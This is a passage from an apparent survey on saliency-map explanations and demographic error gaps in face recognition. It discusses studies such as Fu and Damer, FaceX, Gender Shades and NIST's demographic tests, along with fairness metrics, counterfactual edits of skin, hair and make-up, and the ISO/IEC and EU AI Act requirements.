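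| Method | All regions, 1% false alarms | All regions, 5% | Eyebrows, 1% | Eyebrows, 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DISE | 43.8% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 98.1% |
| Subtree EBP | 27.4% | 79.2% | 6.5% | 94.2% |
| Excitation backpropagation (EBP) | 14.3% | 62.6% | 1.0% | 78.1% |

EBP passes importance back through the positive weights of the network. Subtree EBP, one of the team's two new methods, starts from the neurons that do most to separate mate from non-mate. The other, DISE, blurs two small spots of the probe at a time and records how the comparison changes. Subtree EBP had trouble with eyebrows because the network's neurons did not separate them from the eyes, whereas DISE can blur an eyebrow alone. DISE also benefits somewhat from trying only spots in the parts of the face that usually matter. On a shallower network, Subtree EBP did better overall.

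These results are the best evidence that a map can find the decisive part of a face, at least when the difference is confined to one region, which is rare among real lookalikes. A method could also score well in the game without using the network at all, because subtracting the non-mate from the mate reveals the redrawn region. None of the tested methods does this, but a new one should also have to pass the test with random weights.

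### Comparing faces patch by patch

Ozturk and colleagues avoid the need for a separate explanation by changing the recognition system. Their network, RRFNet, cuts each face into 33 overlapping patches of 28 by 28 pixels, computes an embedding for each patch and averages them. The dot product of two averages is the average of all the dot products between patches:

a·b = (1/33²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (patch i of A)·(patch j of B)

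After division by the lengths of a and b, the similarity is a sum of 1,089 terms, each the exact contribution of one pair of patches. The restriction barely reduced accuracy, which averaged 95.07% over seven test collections, compared with 95.09% for ArcFace.

The terms also show which part of B each patch of A resembled, whereas a separate heatmap of each face shows only how much each patch contributed in total. In matching pairs from LFW, a patch's closest counterpart was in the same position on the other face only 46% of the time. For frontal photographs paired with side views, the figure was 20%. What the network responds to inside a patch remains unknown.

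RRFNet had better deletion and insertion scores than the other methods (0.199 and 0.822 on LFW). However, the researchers tested its maps on RRFNet and those of xFace and xSSAB on ArcFace, so the difference in scores partly reflects the difference between the networks. Anyone auditing a system already in use also still needs a map of that system.

### What people get from the maps

John and colleagues asked 101 people which kind of visualization helped them most. About half worked with deep learning, and 36% had used or implemented explanation methods. The participants saw explanations of networks that estimate gender, age and facial expression. They then answered eight questions, such as which picture best showed why the network had classified someone as angry. The choices were a saliency map made by covering parts of the face, a picture reconstructed from the network's internal features,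 and a synthetic picture of what the network responds to.

Most participants preferred the saliency map, except those who had used or implemented explanation methods. Within that group, people who had also worked with deep learning preferred the synthetic pictures. The study measured preference, not whether participants understood the networks better, and it did not include face verification. It is therefore not evidence that a border guard would notice more of the system's errors with a saliency map.

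The survey describes a more relevant, earlier experiment by Zhong and Deng. They covered the same part of two similar-looking faces, recorded how the similarity changed, and highlighted the differences. With these maps, people's accuracy at telling whether two photographs showed the same person rose from 76% to 83%. However, a map can help people compare faces without showing why the system made its decision.

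Some researchers now want explanations in words. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) argues that heatmaps do not give users or forensic analysts an explanation they can follow. *Found in Translation* (2025) adds a table of named facial areas and their contributions to the map, and *VerLM* (2026) describes a pair in sentences that mention features such as an oval face or almond-shaped eyes. *AlignFace* (2026) compares faces by such attributes and checks its judgments against human ratings. Agreement with those ratings shows only that an explanation is plausible, not that the model relied on the features it mentions. A sentence about almond-shaped eyes should therefore be tested in the same way as a heatmap, by changing the eyes and checking whether the similarity score changes.

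## Comparing maps between demographic groups

A map for one pair of faces may help explain one wrong decision. To find out why a system makes more errors on some groups than on others, researchers make maps for thousands of photographs, combine them by group and compare the results. *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models* (Fu and Damer, 2022) is the most direct attempt.

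### Error gaps in two ArcFace models

Fu and Damer tested two public ArcFace networks, with 100 and 50 layers, on two collections of face photographs. Both networks had been trained on photographs that showed white men more than any other group. BFW (Balanced Faces in the Wild) has 20,000 photographs of 800 people, divided equally among Caucasian, Asian, African and Indian faces and between men and women. RFW (Racial Faces in-the-Wild) has about 10,000 photographs for each of the same four groups but no gender labels.

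The table gives the larger network's error rates on BFW, with one threshold for everyone and a nominal FMR of 0.1%.

| Group | FMR | FNMR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caucasian | 0.04% | 5.7% |
| Asian | 0.36% | 16.0% |
| African | 0.18% | 10.9% |
| Indian | 0.21% | 10.5% |

The network accepted different-person pairs nine times as often for Asian faces as for Caucasian ones, and rejected same-person pairs nearly three times as often. A separate, stricter threshold for Asian faces would not solve this, because it lowers their FMR to 0.039%, about the same as for Caucasian faces in the table, but raises their FNMR to 20.5%. The gap between men and women was much smaller, with an FMR of 0.11% for men and 0.18% for women, and an FNMR of 10.6% for men and 11.0% for women.

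Fu and Damer also report a single fairness score, which is 1 minus the average of the largest FMR gap and the largest FNMR gap. With the rounded figures in the table, it is

1 − ½ × (0.0032 + 0.103) = 0.947

The ninefold difference in false matches lowers this score by only 0.0016, so a score near 1 is not much reassurance.

On RFW, the FMR at the same nominal setting was 1.0% for Caucasian faces and 8 to 9% for the other groups. The paper does not explain why all four rates are far above 0.1%. The FNMR was highest for Caucasian faces, at 0.5%, but each group had 3,000 same-person pairs, so that is only about 15 errors, compared with 6 to 12 for each of the other groups.

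### Mean maps and variation maps

Fu and Damer made a Score-CAM map of every photograph and its mirror image, using the embedding in place of a class score. Let aₖ(i, j) be the score of the pixel in row i and column j for photograph k, and N the number of photographs in the group. The group's mean map is

m(i, j) = (1/N) × Σₖ aₖ(i, j)

Its variation map is the standard deviation at each pixel:

v(i, j) = √[ (1/N) × Σₖ (aₖ(i, j) − m(i, j))² ]

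The difference between two groups is

d(i, j) = |v₁(i, j) − v₂(i, j)|

Suppose a pixel on the chin has saliency scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 in four photographs from one group, and 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 in four from another. Both means are 0.5, so the mean maps are equal at that pixel. The standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.3, so their difference, d, is 0.2.

The mean maps of the four groups were nearly identical despite the large differences in error rates, but the variation maps differed. The variation maps for Asian faces differed most from those for Caucasian faces on the cheeks and forehead, those for African faces around the mouth, chin and forehead, and those for Indian faces on the nose and outer eye corners. The maps for men and women differed most on the forehead and chin. These patterns were similar for both networks and, where tested, both collections.

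These regions are only approximate, because the last convolutional layer of these networks has a grid of just 7 by 7 cells. Fu and Damer also average each difference map with its mirror image, so it contains at most 28 independent values. Because d is an absolute value, it doesn't show which group varied more. The paper's text seems to describe greater variation for Caucasian faces, the group with the fewest errors on BFW, but the wording is ambiguous.

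### From a region to a cause

Fu and Damer suggest that these regions might cause the network to behave differently for different groups. But they did not alter any regions, so they did not test whether the chin, for example, contributes to errors on African faces. Each variation map also combines all the photographs in a group, whether or not the network made errors on them. Agreement between the two networks adds little evidence because they have similar designs and the same loss function.

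As further support, Fu and Damer cite a study of face measurements in which the chin and mouth regions differed most between African Americans and Caucasians. The study had no data on Asian or Indian faces. Three regions chosen at random from six would include both the chin and the mouth 20% of the time. Even if the agreement between the maps and the measurements is real, it may only mean that the network responds differently to chins of different shapes, which need not cause errors.

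Differences between the photographs could also explain the difference between groups. In *Explainability of the Implications of Supervised and Unsupervised Face Image Quality Estimations* (2021), Fu and Damer used a 100-layer ArcFace network to make the same kind of map for 15,000 photographs, which they sorted by image quality. The mean maps of the best and worst 10% looked alike, but the maps of the worst varied much more, especially near the edges of the picture. The groups in the 2022 study also had similar mean maps but different amounts of variation. BFW has equal numbers of people in each group, but their photographs may not be equally sharp or well lit. If variation really was greater for Caucasian faces, low-quality photographs of the other groups would be an unlikely explanation, though differences in pose, expression or hairstyle could still matter.

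The mapping method could also introduce differences between groups. Score-CAM multiplies the image by a mask. If black is coded as 0, a mask that halves pixel values lowers a light pixel of 0.8 by 0.4 but a dark pixel of 0.3 by only 0.15. The same mask therefore changes light skin more than dark skin, even before the network processes the image.

Huber, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Are Explainability Tools Gender Biased?*, tested whether Grad-CAM works equally well for men and women. Their networks detected attempts to fool face recognition with a printed photo, a video or a mask. The researchers ran deletion and insertion tests, measured the average error, and adjusted for each network's different starting error for men and women. For a network trained on both, the results were:

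| Test | Men | Women | Better result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | 0.104 | 0.109 | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.052 | 0.059 | Lower |

Huber and colleagues see this as gender bias in the maps. However, the maps were better for women on one test and for men on the other, while the error was higher for women on both. This network may therefore handle incomplete pictures of women less well, whichever pixels are missing. Comparing the maps with random ones would help settle this.

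The following checks would help separate the explanations for the differences that Fu and Damer found:

| Check | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| Split one group at random into two halves with different people, and compare their variation maps | How large a difference arises by chance |
| Match the groups' photographs for pose, lighting, sharpness and hairstyle | Whether the difference comes from the photographs |
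| Repeat the maps with random weights | Whether the difference appears without any training |
| Use the same photographs with networks trained on different groups | Whether the difference depends on what the network learned |
| Alter one region in every group and measure FMR and FNMR again | Whether the region contributes to the error gap |

Only the last check directly tests whether a region contributes to the errors. It needs a control, because altering any part of the face may increase errors. If the chin matters, altering it should change the gap between groups more than altering another region of the same size. Williford and colleagues have shown that software can redraw one region of a face for such a test.

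### Different methods find different differences

In *Distill and De-bias*, Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021) did find differences between groups' mean maps. They averaged Grad-CAM maps from ArcFace and another network, Crystalface, and the highlighted regions differed between men and women and between people with light and dark skin. They trained their ArcFace network themselves and used a different mapping method from Fu and Damer, so either could explain why the results disagree.

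*Gradient Attention Balance Network* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used gradient maps and found that the sensitive region was smaller for darker-skinned people than for Caucasians. The researchers believe this narrow focus leads to that group's higher error rates. By contrast, *Frequency Matters* (Huber, Boutros and Damer, 2025) describes a 2024 study that used maps for pairs of faces and found that importance was more widely spread in networks with larger gaps between groups than in a baseline network. An auditor therefore cannot treat either a narrow or a wide map as a general sign of bias.

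*Deep Learning for Face Recognition* (Nagpal, Singh and colleagues, 2019) compared a network trained only on white faces with one trained only on black faces. At a false match rate of 1%, the network trained on white faces correctly accepted 79.2% of same-person pairs of white faces and 34.3% of those of black faces. The network trained on black faces accepted 28.9% of the white pairs and 84.3% of the black pairs. It responded most to the lips and the area above the eyes, while the network trained on white faces responded to more of the face, including its outline.

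The white faces came from a collection of 336 people and the black faces from one of 10,409, so the highlighted regions may differ because the collections do. Nagpal and colleagues repeated the accuracy test on RFW and saw a similar trend. This makes it less likely that the collections explain the accuracy gap, but it does not show why the highlighted regions differed.

### Training the maps to match

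If unequal maps cause unequal errors, making the maps more alike should reduce the error gap. Huang and colleagues tried this in two ways. One was to train the face recognition network to keep a second network from guessing a person's racial group from the gradient map. The other was to erase the highest-scoring parts of the training photographs so that the face recognition network had to use more of the face. They also tried two methods that do not use maps, erasing random parts of the photographs and adding a term to the loss to even out the network's confidence across groups.

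The table shows accuracy on RFW after training on a collection with equal numbers of people from each group.

| Training | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.64% | 1.11 |
| Random parts erased | 95.18% | 0.78 |
| Highest-scoring parts erased | 95.32% | 0.64 |
| Maps matched across groups | 95.11% | 0.63 |
| Confidence term | 95.36% | 0.65 |
| Both map methods and the confidence term | 95.05% | 0.56 |

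Both map methods narrowed the gap, but the confidence term narrowed it about as much without maps. Erasing random parts reduced the gap about 70% as much as erasing the highest-scoring parts. With 6,000 pairs per group, chance alone can move a group's accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, so the differences between 0.63, 0.64 and 0.65 could be due to chance. The combined method also lowered accuracy on Caucasian faces from 96.18% to 95.78%, which accounts for part of the narrower gap.

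These results show that a training method based on maps can reduce inequality. They are weak evidence that unequal maps caused the inequality, since other changes to training had similar effects.

### Leaving a group out on purpose

Huber, Boutros and Damer created the bias themselves, so they knew its source. They trained one network on four groups and four others with one group left out each time. Their maps do not show regions of the face. They split a photograph into frequency bands, where low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies describe fine detail. They then removed one band from both photographs in a pair:

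importance of a band = |similarity before removal − similarity after removal|

Leaving African faces out of the training data reduced accuracy on African pairs from 92.92% to 80.25%. Low frequencies, which were already more important for African faces than for the others, became even more important. Both networks were tested on the same photographs, so the photographs can't explain this change, which makes this much better evidence than a comparison of groups within a single network.

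The change in importance does not measure inequality between groups. When Huber and colleagues left Caucasian faces out of the training data, low frequencies also became more important for those faces, but the accuracy gap between groups narrowed. The standard deviation of accuracy fell from 1.05 to 0.86 because the network lost accuracy on the group it had recognised best. Even the network trained on all four groups had different frequency patterns for different groups, which could be due to differences in the photographs or in the faces themselves.

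### Make-up and gender classifiers

Maps have been more useful for finding shortcuts in classifiers that guess a person's gender from one photograph. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, combined maps from many photographs as follows:

1. Fit a three-dimensional face model to the photograph, so that each point on the face has a matching point on a standard frontal face.
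2. Cover one small patch of the photograph at a time, and record how much the classifier's confidence falls.
3. Add each fall to the matching place on the standard face, and divide by the number of times a patch covered that place.
4. Average the results over all photographs.

Without step 1, an average could mix one person's nose with another person's cheek, and a difference in pose between two groups could look like a difference in how the network treats them. The average hardly changed after about 1,000 photographs. These maps also passed the test with random weights.

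The gender classifier's map highlighted the corners of the eyes. John and colleagues had expected it to highlight the mouth, jaw and cheeks, where facial hair and bone structure differ. The training photographs showed celebrities, many wearing make-up, so the researchers suspected that the classifier was using eye make-up. They tested this with a few photographs from the internet. In every case, the classifier was less confident that a man was male when he wore eye make-up, and sometimes it changed its answer. Its confidence that a woman was female also dropped when she wore no make-up, but by less.

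The test was small, and photographs taken with and without make-up may differ in other ways. But the researchers used the map to form a hypothesis and then tested it by other means, which is more convincing than the map alone.

Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *FaceX*, divided the picture into 19 regions, including skin, hair, lips, earrings and glasses. For each photograph, they computed the average Grad-CAM score in a region:

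score of a region = (sum of the map's scores in the region) / (number of pixels in the region)

FaceX divides the total score of a facial region by the number of pixels it covers, then averages the result over all photographs in which the region appears. If the lips cover 200 pixels in a photograph and have a total score of 120, their score for that photograph is 0.6. FaceX also displays the small image patches with the highest scores, because a highlighted mouth could indicate lipstick, a smile or a beard.

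To test the method, Sarridis and colleagues selected training data with a 99% correlation between gender and another feature. In one case, 99% of the women wore lipstick and 99% of the men did not. The lips then ranked first among the 19 regions, and the patches showed lipstick. Across 12 experiments with gender or age as the target, the average rank of the correlated feature was 2.25. The method did worst with glasses in the gender task, ranking them sixth.

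The ordinary training data already linked gender with several of these features, so a high rank is not always due to the planted correlation:

| Region | Rank with ordinary data | Rank with that feature planted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lips | 1 | 1 |
| Necklace | 3 | 2 |
| Earrings | 6 | 5 |
| Hair | 18 | 3 |

Hair is the clearest success. The lips would have ranked first anyway, though they fell to 13th for a classifier trained on FairFace, a collection better balanced by gender and race. Earrings ranked fourth for that classifier, higher than for the one trained on the ordinary celebrity photographs. Sarridis and colleagues see this as a possible bias in FairFace, but Grad-CAM's coarse cells may instead be spreading high scores from the face onto small objects beside it.

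When the researchers planted two features at once, one usually ranked near the top, but the other had an average rank of 6.67. They suggest that the classifier needed only the easier feature. That is plausible, but the map may instead have failed to show a second feature that the classifier did use. To tell which happened, one would have to change each feature and measure the classifier's output.

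### Why matching errors are different

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) points out that media coverage often confused gender classification with face recognition. The difference matters for saliency maps. A gender classifier assigns each photograph one of a few labels. If lipstick predicts "female" in the training data, the classifier can use it as a shortcut and will tend to misclassify men who wear it. Adding lipstick to a photograph is one way to test this.

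Lipstick does not identify a person, so it cannot be the same kind of shortcut in face verification. It may still cause errors, for example if a woman wears it in only one of two photographs of her, or if two strangers wear similar make-up. A map that highlights the lips in a single photograph cannot show which of these cases applies.

A verification system can also have unequal error rates while using the same parts of everyone's face. Suppose the similarity scores of different-person pairs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The average is 0.10 in one group and 0.15 in the other, perhaps because the training data contained fewer people from the second group and the network learned to separate them less well. With a threshold of 0.4, the FMR is 0.13% in the first group and 0.62% in the second, and no single region of the face has to be responsible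 for the difference.

These group maps do not show the threshold. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues studied classifiers trained to recognise smiles on data in which smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie. They measured the share of the map's total score that fell on the necktie area. Several kinds of retraining reduced this share and also made the classifier fairer. Changing the threshold, another way to adjust fairness, did not affect the maps because the network stayed the same. Two face verification systems that differ only in their thresholds could therefore have identical group maps but very different FMRs and FNMRs. Auditors have to measure these rates separately, as official audits do.

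### Fake-face detectors and privacy tools

A fake-face detector classifies one picture as real or manipulated, so it can learn shortcuts much as a gender classifier can. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes earlier findings of large racial gaps in error rates, along with training data that consisted overwhelmingly of Caucasian faces. Such data can accidentally link a person's appearance to the label "fake". The gaps persist in recent detectors. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that average AUCs above 98% can hide substantial differences in performance between skin tones and genders.

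*FaireReL* (2026) introduces a detector designed to reduce these gaps and compares its Grad-CAM maps with those of an earlier detector. The new maps are more concentrated on the centre of the face and less on hair and background. However, the comparison shows only twelve images, one for each of six gender and race subgroups in each of two collections. That is too few to distinguish differences between groups from differences between individual pictures. A better test would average thousands of maps by region, as in FaceX, and then change the hair or background to see whether the detector's errors change.

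*FairDeFace* (2025) uses gradient-based maps to look for the source of group differences in tools that alter photographs to prevent face recognition. The maps are meant to highlight the parts of the face that a tool changed most, but subtracting the original photograph from the altered one would show those changes exactly. A saliency map is more useful for studying whether the changed pixels affect recognition. Researchers can check the result by restoring the original pixels one region at a time.

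## Error-rate audits and altered face images

If a saliency map suggests that a system makes more errors on women because of make-up, two kinds of measurement can check this without access to the inside of the system. An audit counts the errors for each group, which shows whether there is a gap and how large it is. An experiment that adds or removes make-up and leaves the rest of the face alone shows whether make-up contributes to the errors.

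### The first audits

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups, especially if most of the test photographs show one group. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of faces and 86.2% of another. They assembled a more balanced set of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and used it to test three commercial gender classifiers. The table gives the classifiers' error rates.

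| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Face++ was as accurate on darker men as on lighter men, but it misclassified a third of the darker women. An audit that looked at skin type and gender separately would have understated this problem. The African and European photographs may have differed in quality, but Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern among the South African members of parliament alone.

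*Gender Shades* tested gender classification, not face recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit, published a study of face recognition errors in December 2019. It covered 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. Most of the photograph collections did not record race, so NIST substituted country of birth and used only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

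NIST found differences between groups in most of the algorithms. False positive rates often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100, but false negative rates usually varied by less than a factor of 3. The study did not look for causes, as its main author, Patrick Grother, said in Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*.

### NIST's latest results

For one-to-one verification, NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, divides people into 50 groups by sex, five age ranges and five regions of birth. NIST measures the false match rate (FMR) by comparing good frontal portraits of two different people from the same group. These pairs are harder to tell apart than random ones, and they reflect the realistic case of an impostor who chooses the passport of someone similar. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.003%,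 or about 1 in 33,000.

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, showed that the false match rate (FMR) for a single group can be far from the overall rate. At the same threshold, one algorithm from 2023 had an FMR of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The last rate is about 220 times the first.

Errors multiply when a system searches a database, because it compares the photograph with every face in it. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return someone. If the comparisons are independent and N people are in the database,

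FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is about N × FMR when the result is small. Grother's example is a casino that compares its visitors with 500 known cheats at an FMR of one in a million. The FPIR is then 1 in 2,000, so 10,000 visitors a day would cause about five false alarms.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (last updated 22 December 2025) describes a search test with about 350,000 people in the database. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women returned a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. NIST also gives an example in which the rate for West African women was 19 times that for Eastern European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that for Eastern European women, so large gaps are not inevitable.

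False matches occur mostly within a group, so these ratios depend partly on how many people from each group are in the database. The test had 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. NIST therefore estimates the underlying FMR by dividing a group's FPIR by the number of its members in the database. The table applies this to the two examples.

| Group | FPIR compared with Eastern European women | Estimated FMR compared with Eastern European women |
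| --- | --- | --- |
| East Asian women | 200 times | about 60 times |
| West African women | 19 times | about 50 times |

Most of the difference between 200 and 19 therefore comes from the composition of the database, not from how well the algorithms tell the women apart. The estimate is rough because it leaves out matches across groups and is somewhat too low when the FPIR is as high as 40%.

NIST generally finds more false positives for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young. It attributes these differences to training data with too little variety and to training that doesn't aim for equal rates across groups. Grother observed that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits this explanation. So does the experiment in which Huber and colleagues left groups out of the training data.

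False negatives depend more on the photograph. NIST's examples are poor lighting that underexposes dark skin and a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people. A saliency map of such a photograph might highlight the eyes and nose as usual, even though the remedy is better lighting or an adjustable camera.

### Gap or ratio

Auditors can compare two error rates by subtracting them or by dividing them, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Here are the FMRs of two systems for two groups:

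| System | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1% | 3% | 2 percentage points | 3 |
| B | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 percentage points | 10 |

System B looks fairer by the gap, while system A looks fairer by the ratio. The figures for A are an example from ISO/IEC (2024), the international standard for measuring such differences. The figures for B are the rates NIST reported for white men and black women using one algorithm, as quoted in the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. The association, which represents the industry, stresses that these rates are at most 0.1%.

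That point is fair for unlocking a phone, but less so for a search. If a database contains 1,000 people from the same group as the person in the photograph, the formula above gives system B an FPIR of 9.5% for the first group and 63% for the second. The gap between the groups grows from 0.09 percentage points to 54. System A's rates would be nearly equal, but only because it would return a false match in almost every search for either group.

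A stricter threshold can also shrink the gap between two groups' FMRs while increasing their ratio. In the earlier example with normally distributed similarity scores, a threshold of 0.4 gave FMRs of 0.13% and 0.62%. Raising it to 0.5 lowers them to about 0.003% and 0.023%. The gap shrinks from 0.49 to 0.02 percentage points, while the ratio rises from 4.6 to 7.3. Whether this change makes the system fairer therefore depends on which measure is used.

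For more than two groups, ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires two summary measures, according to NIST. One divides the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates:

maximum over geometric mean = highest rate / (rate 1 × rate 2 × … × rate n)^(1/n)

The other measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is based on the average difference in error rate between pairs of groups, divided by the average error rate. Like ratios, both measures stay the same if every group's error rate halves.

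For the error rates that Fu and Damer measured on BFW, the ratio of the maximum to the geometric mean is 2.4 for false matches and 1.6 for false non-matches, so false matches are more unequal by this measure. Fu and Damer's own fairness score, which uses gaps, gives nearly all the weight to false non-matches.

Ratios of error rates are unreliable when errors are rare. With a true false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, an auditor expects one false match in 10,000 pairs, and a second by chance would double the measured rate. The safest report gives the rates themselves, with the number of pairs, the threshold and the uncertainty.

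### Changing skin tone

The groups compared in an audit differ in many ways. The darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades* may also have had different hairstyles, make-up and face shapes from the lighter-skinned women. Altering one feature in a photograph keeps the rest constant, so any change in the classifier's output must come from the alteration.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, changed the skin tone in photographs to look for the cause of gender classifiers' high error rate for darker-skinned women. They used two methods. One shifted the brightness of the skin so that its most common value matched a chosen target. The other, optimal transport, matched the skin's whole range of colours to that of another face while changing the colours as little as possible overall.

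If skin tone caused the higher error rate for darker-skinned women, lightening the skin in their photos should remove most of the extra errors. Suppose a classifier gets 30 of 100 darker-skinned women wrong and 5 of 100 lighter-skinned women. If it still gets 29 of the darker-skinned women wrong after lightening, skin tone can account for very little of the difference. Muthukumar and colleagues found that the classifier's answers changed little when they altered skin tone, and concluded that skin tone did not cause the gap.

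The finding that skin colour itself was not responsible for the errors doesn't contradict *Gender Shades*, which measured how errors vary with skin type and did not test why. Women with darker skin were misclassified more often, and the errors affected them just the same whatever the cause. But the cause matters for the remedy, because adding brighter and darker copies of the same faces to the training data would probably help less than adding photographs of more people.

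### Hair and make-up

Muthukumar and colleagues also cropped the photographs to exclude the hair, and the gap remained. They then used an explanation method to look for features whose presence or absence would change the network's answer. The method identified differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks, and identified lip and eye make-up as strong signs of a female face. This evidence is weaker than the rest of the study's because it comes from explaining the network rather than altering the features.

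Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms*, tested gender classifiers on artificial faces instead of edited photographs. A neural network generated series of faces that differed in a chosen attribute, such as skin tone or hair length, but were otherwise as similar as possible. People then rated the pictures, because making the skin darker might also have added a beard or changed the hairstyle.

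The researchers' tests on ordinary photographs suggested that the classifiers were biased by gender and skin colour, while their tests on artificial faces showed effects of gender, hair length, age and facial hair. Like Muthukumar and colleagues, they therefore found that skin colour mattered less than a comparison of groups suggests.

The two studies' findings about hair seem to conflict because the studies tested different things. Hair length can affect errors without explaining the gap between two groups, because it contributes to the gap only if the groups wear their hair at different lengths. For example, suppose short hair raises the error rate for women by 10 percentage points. If 60% of women in one group and 20% in another have short hair, hair length accounts for 0.4 × 10 = 4 points of the gap. If the shares are equal, it accounts for none. Cropping out all hair is also a different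 test from making long hair short.

In *Is Face Recognition Sexist? No, Gendered Hairstyles and Biology Are*, Albiero and Bowyer (2020) investigated why face recognition often has both a higher FMR and a higher FNMR for women than for men. Women's hair tends to cover more of the face. When Albiero and Bowyer compared images with equal amounts of visible face, women's FNMR was lower than men's.

*Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy Explained by Hairstyles, Makeup, and Facial Morphology*, a more cautious follow-up by Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), reports that equalising the visible area of the face reduced the difference in false non-match rate between women and men. Women had the lower rate when the photographs were also balanced for make-up. This supports the suspicion that make-up in only one of two photographs can cause a false non-match.

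Both studies suggest that the higher FMR arises because pictures of two different women are more alike than pictures of two different men, not because of hair or make-up. That may be so, but "biology" is a strong word for it, since similarity also depends on the photographs and on how one measures it. Selecting pictures with equal visible area may also change which women are compared, and editing the same pictures would avoid this.

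### How realistic the altered faces are

Darkening the skin in a finished photograph does not reproduce how a camera would have exposed a darker face or how light would have reflected from it. An experiment that edits photographs this way can therefore miss the underexposure that NIST describes. The result of Muthukumar and colleagues is best read as applying to skin colour in the finished picture, not to every effect of having dark skin.

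Editing can also leave traces that affect a network more than the intended change does, as can happen when grey squares are used to cover parts of an image in perturbation maps. A control edit of similar size that leaves the feature unchanged helps separate the two effects. If changing the lipstick raises the error rate by 5 percentage points and redrawing the lips in their original colour raises it by 4, the colour accounts for only about 1 point. If an edit has no effect, the result is informative only if people can see the change.

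A face generator is trained on photographs, so it may draw some groups less convincingly than others. Its faces also don't belong to real people. This matters little when auditing gender classification, because people can judge a generated face's apparent gender, but auditing face verification requires knowing whether two pictures show the same person.

In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) collected 555,000 human annotations for 10,200 artificial faces in 48,000 pairs, including judgments of whether the two faces in a pair showed the same person. Measured against these judgments, three recognition networks were less accurate for Black and East Asian faces, in line with NIST's results from real photographs. However, people are generally worse at telling apart faces from groups they see less often, so the human judgments may contain the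 same type of bias that the study was testing for.

### Where edits and maps agree

The experiments support some of what saliency maps had suggested. The map for John and colleagues' gender classifier highlighted the corners of the eyes, and FaceX ranked the lips first. Both results fit the finding that eye and lip make-up are strong signs of a female face. The agreement is weaker evidence because it rests partly on another explanation method, although John and colleagues also tried a few photographs with and without make-up.

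The results disagree most clearly about hair. FaceX ranked it 18th of 19 regions for a classifier trained on celebrity photographs, while Balakrishnan and colleagues found that hair length affected gender classifiers. The studies tested different networks, so both results could be right. Saliency maps also have trouble showing this effect. FaceX averages the scores of all the pixels in the hair, which dilutes the scores of a few important ones. And when short hair misleads a classifier, the picture contains no long hair to highlight.

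Fu and Damer's variation maps for men and women differed most on the forehead and chin. Hair often covers the forehead, so Albiero and Bowyer's result may help explain the difference there. The maps alone don't show whether it was caused by a fringe, the shape of the forehead or the lighting.

### What standards and law require

ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in October 2024, sets out how to plan a test, choose a threshold, calculate differences between groups and report the uncertainty. Testers must also report how the operator manages the threshold. ISO/IEC states that the standard gives no guidance on how to establish what causes differences between groups, and that using it does not require detailed knowledge of the algorithm. The standard names make-up and hairstyle as relevant but does not discuss them explicitly. It does not call for saliency maps, and a tester could comply without access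 to the network. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and ISO/IEC has listed it for revision since January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law that entered into force on 1 August 2024, classes several biometric uses as high-risk, including identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive characteristics and recognising emotions. The biometric category excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as those that unlock a phone.

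The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and take steps to correct them. Their technical documentation must cover accuracy for the specific groups on whom the system is meant to be used. The systems must also be appropriately accurate and, where relevant, protected against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. When a system identifies people at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

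The EU AI Act's bans, which include most real-time face recognition by police in public places, have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its duties on high-risk biometric systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so providers need to check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

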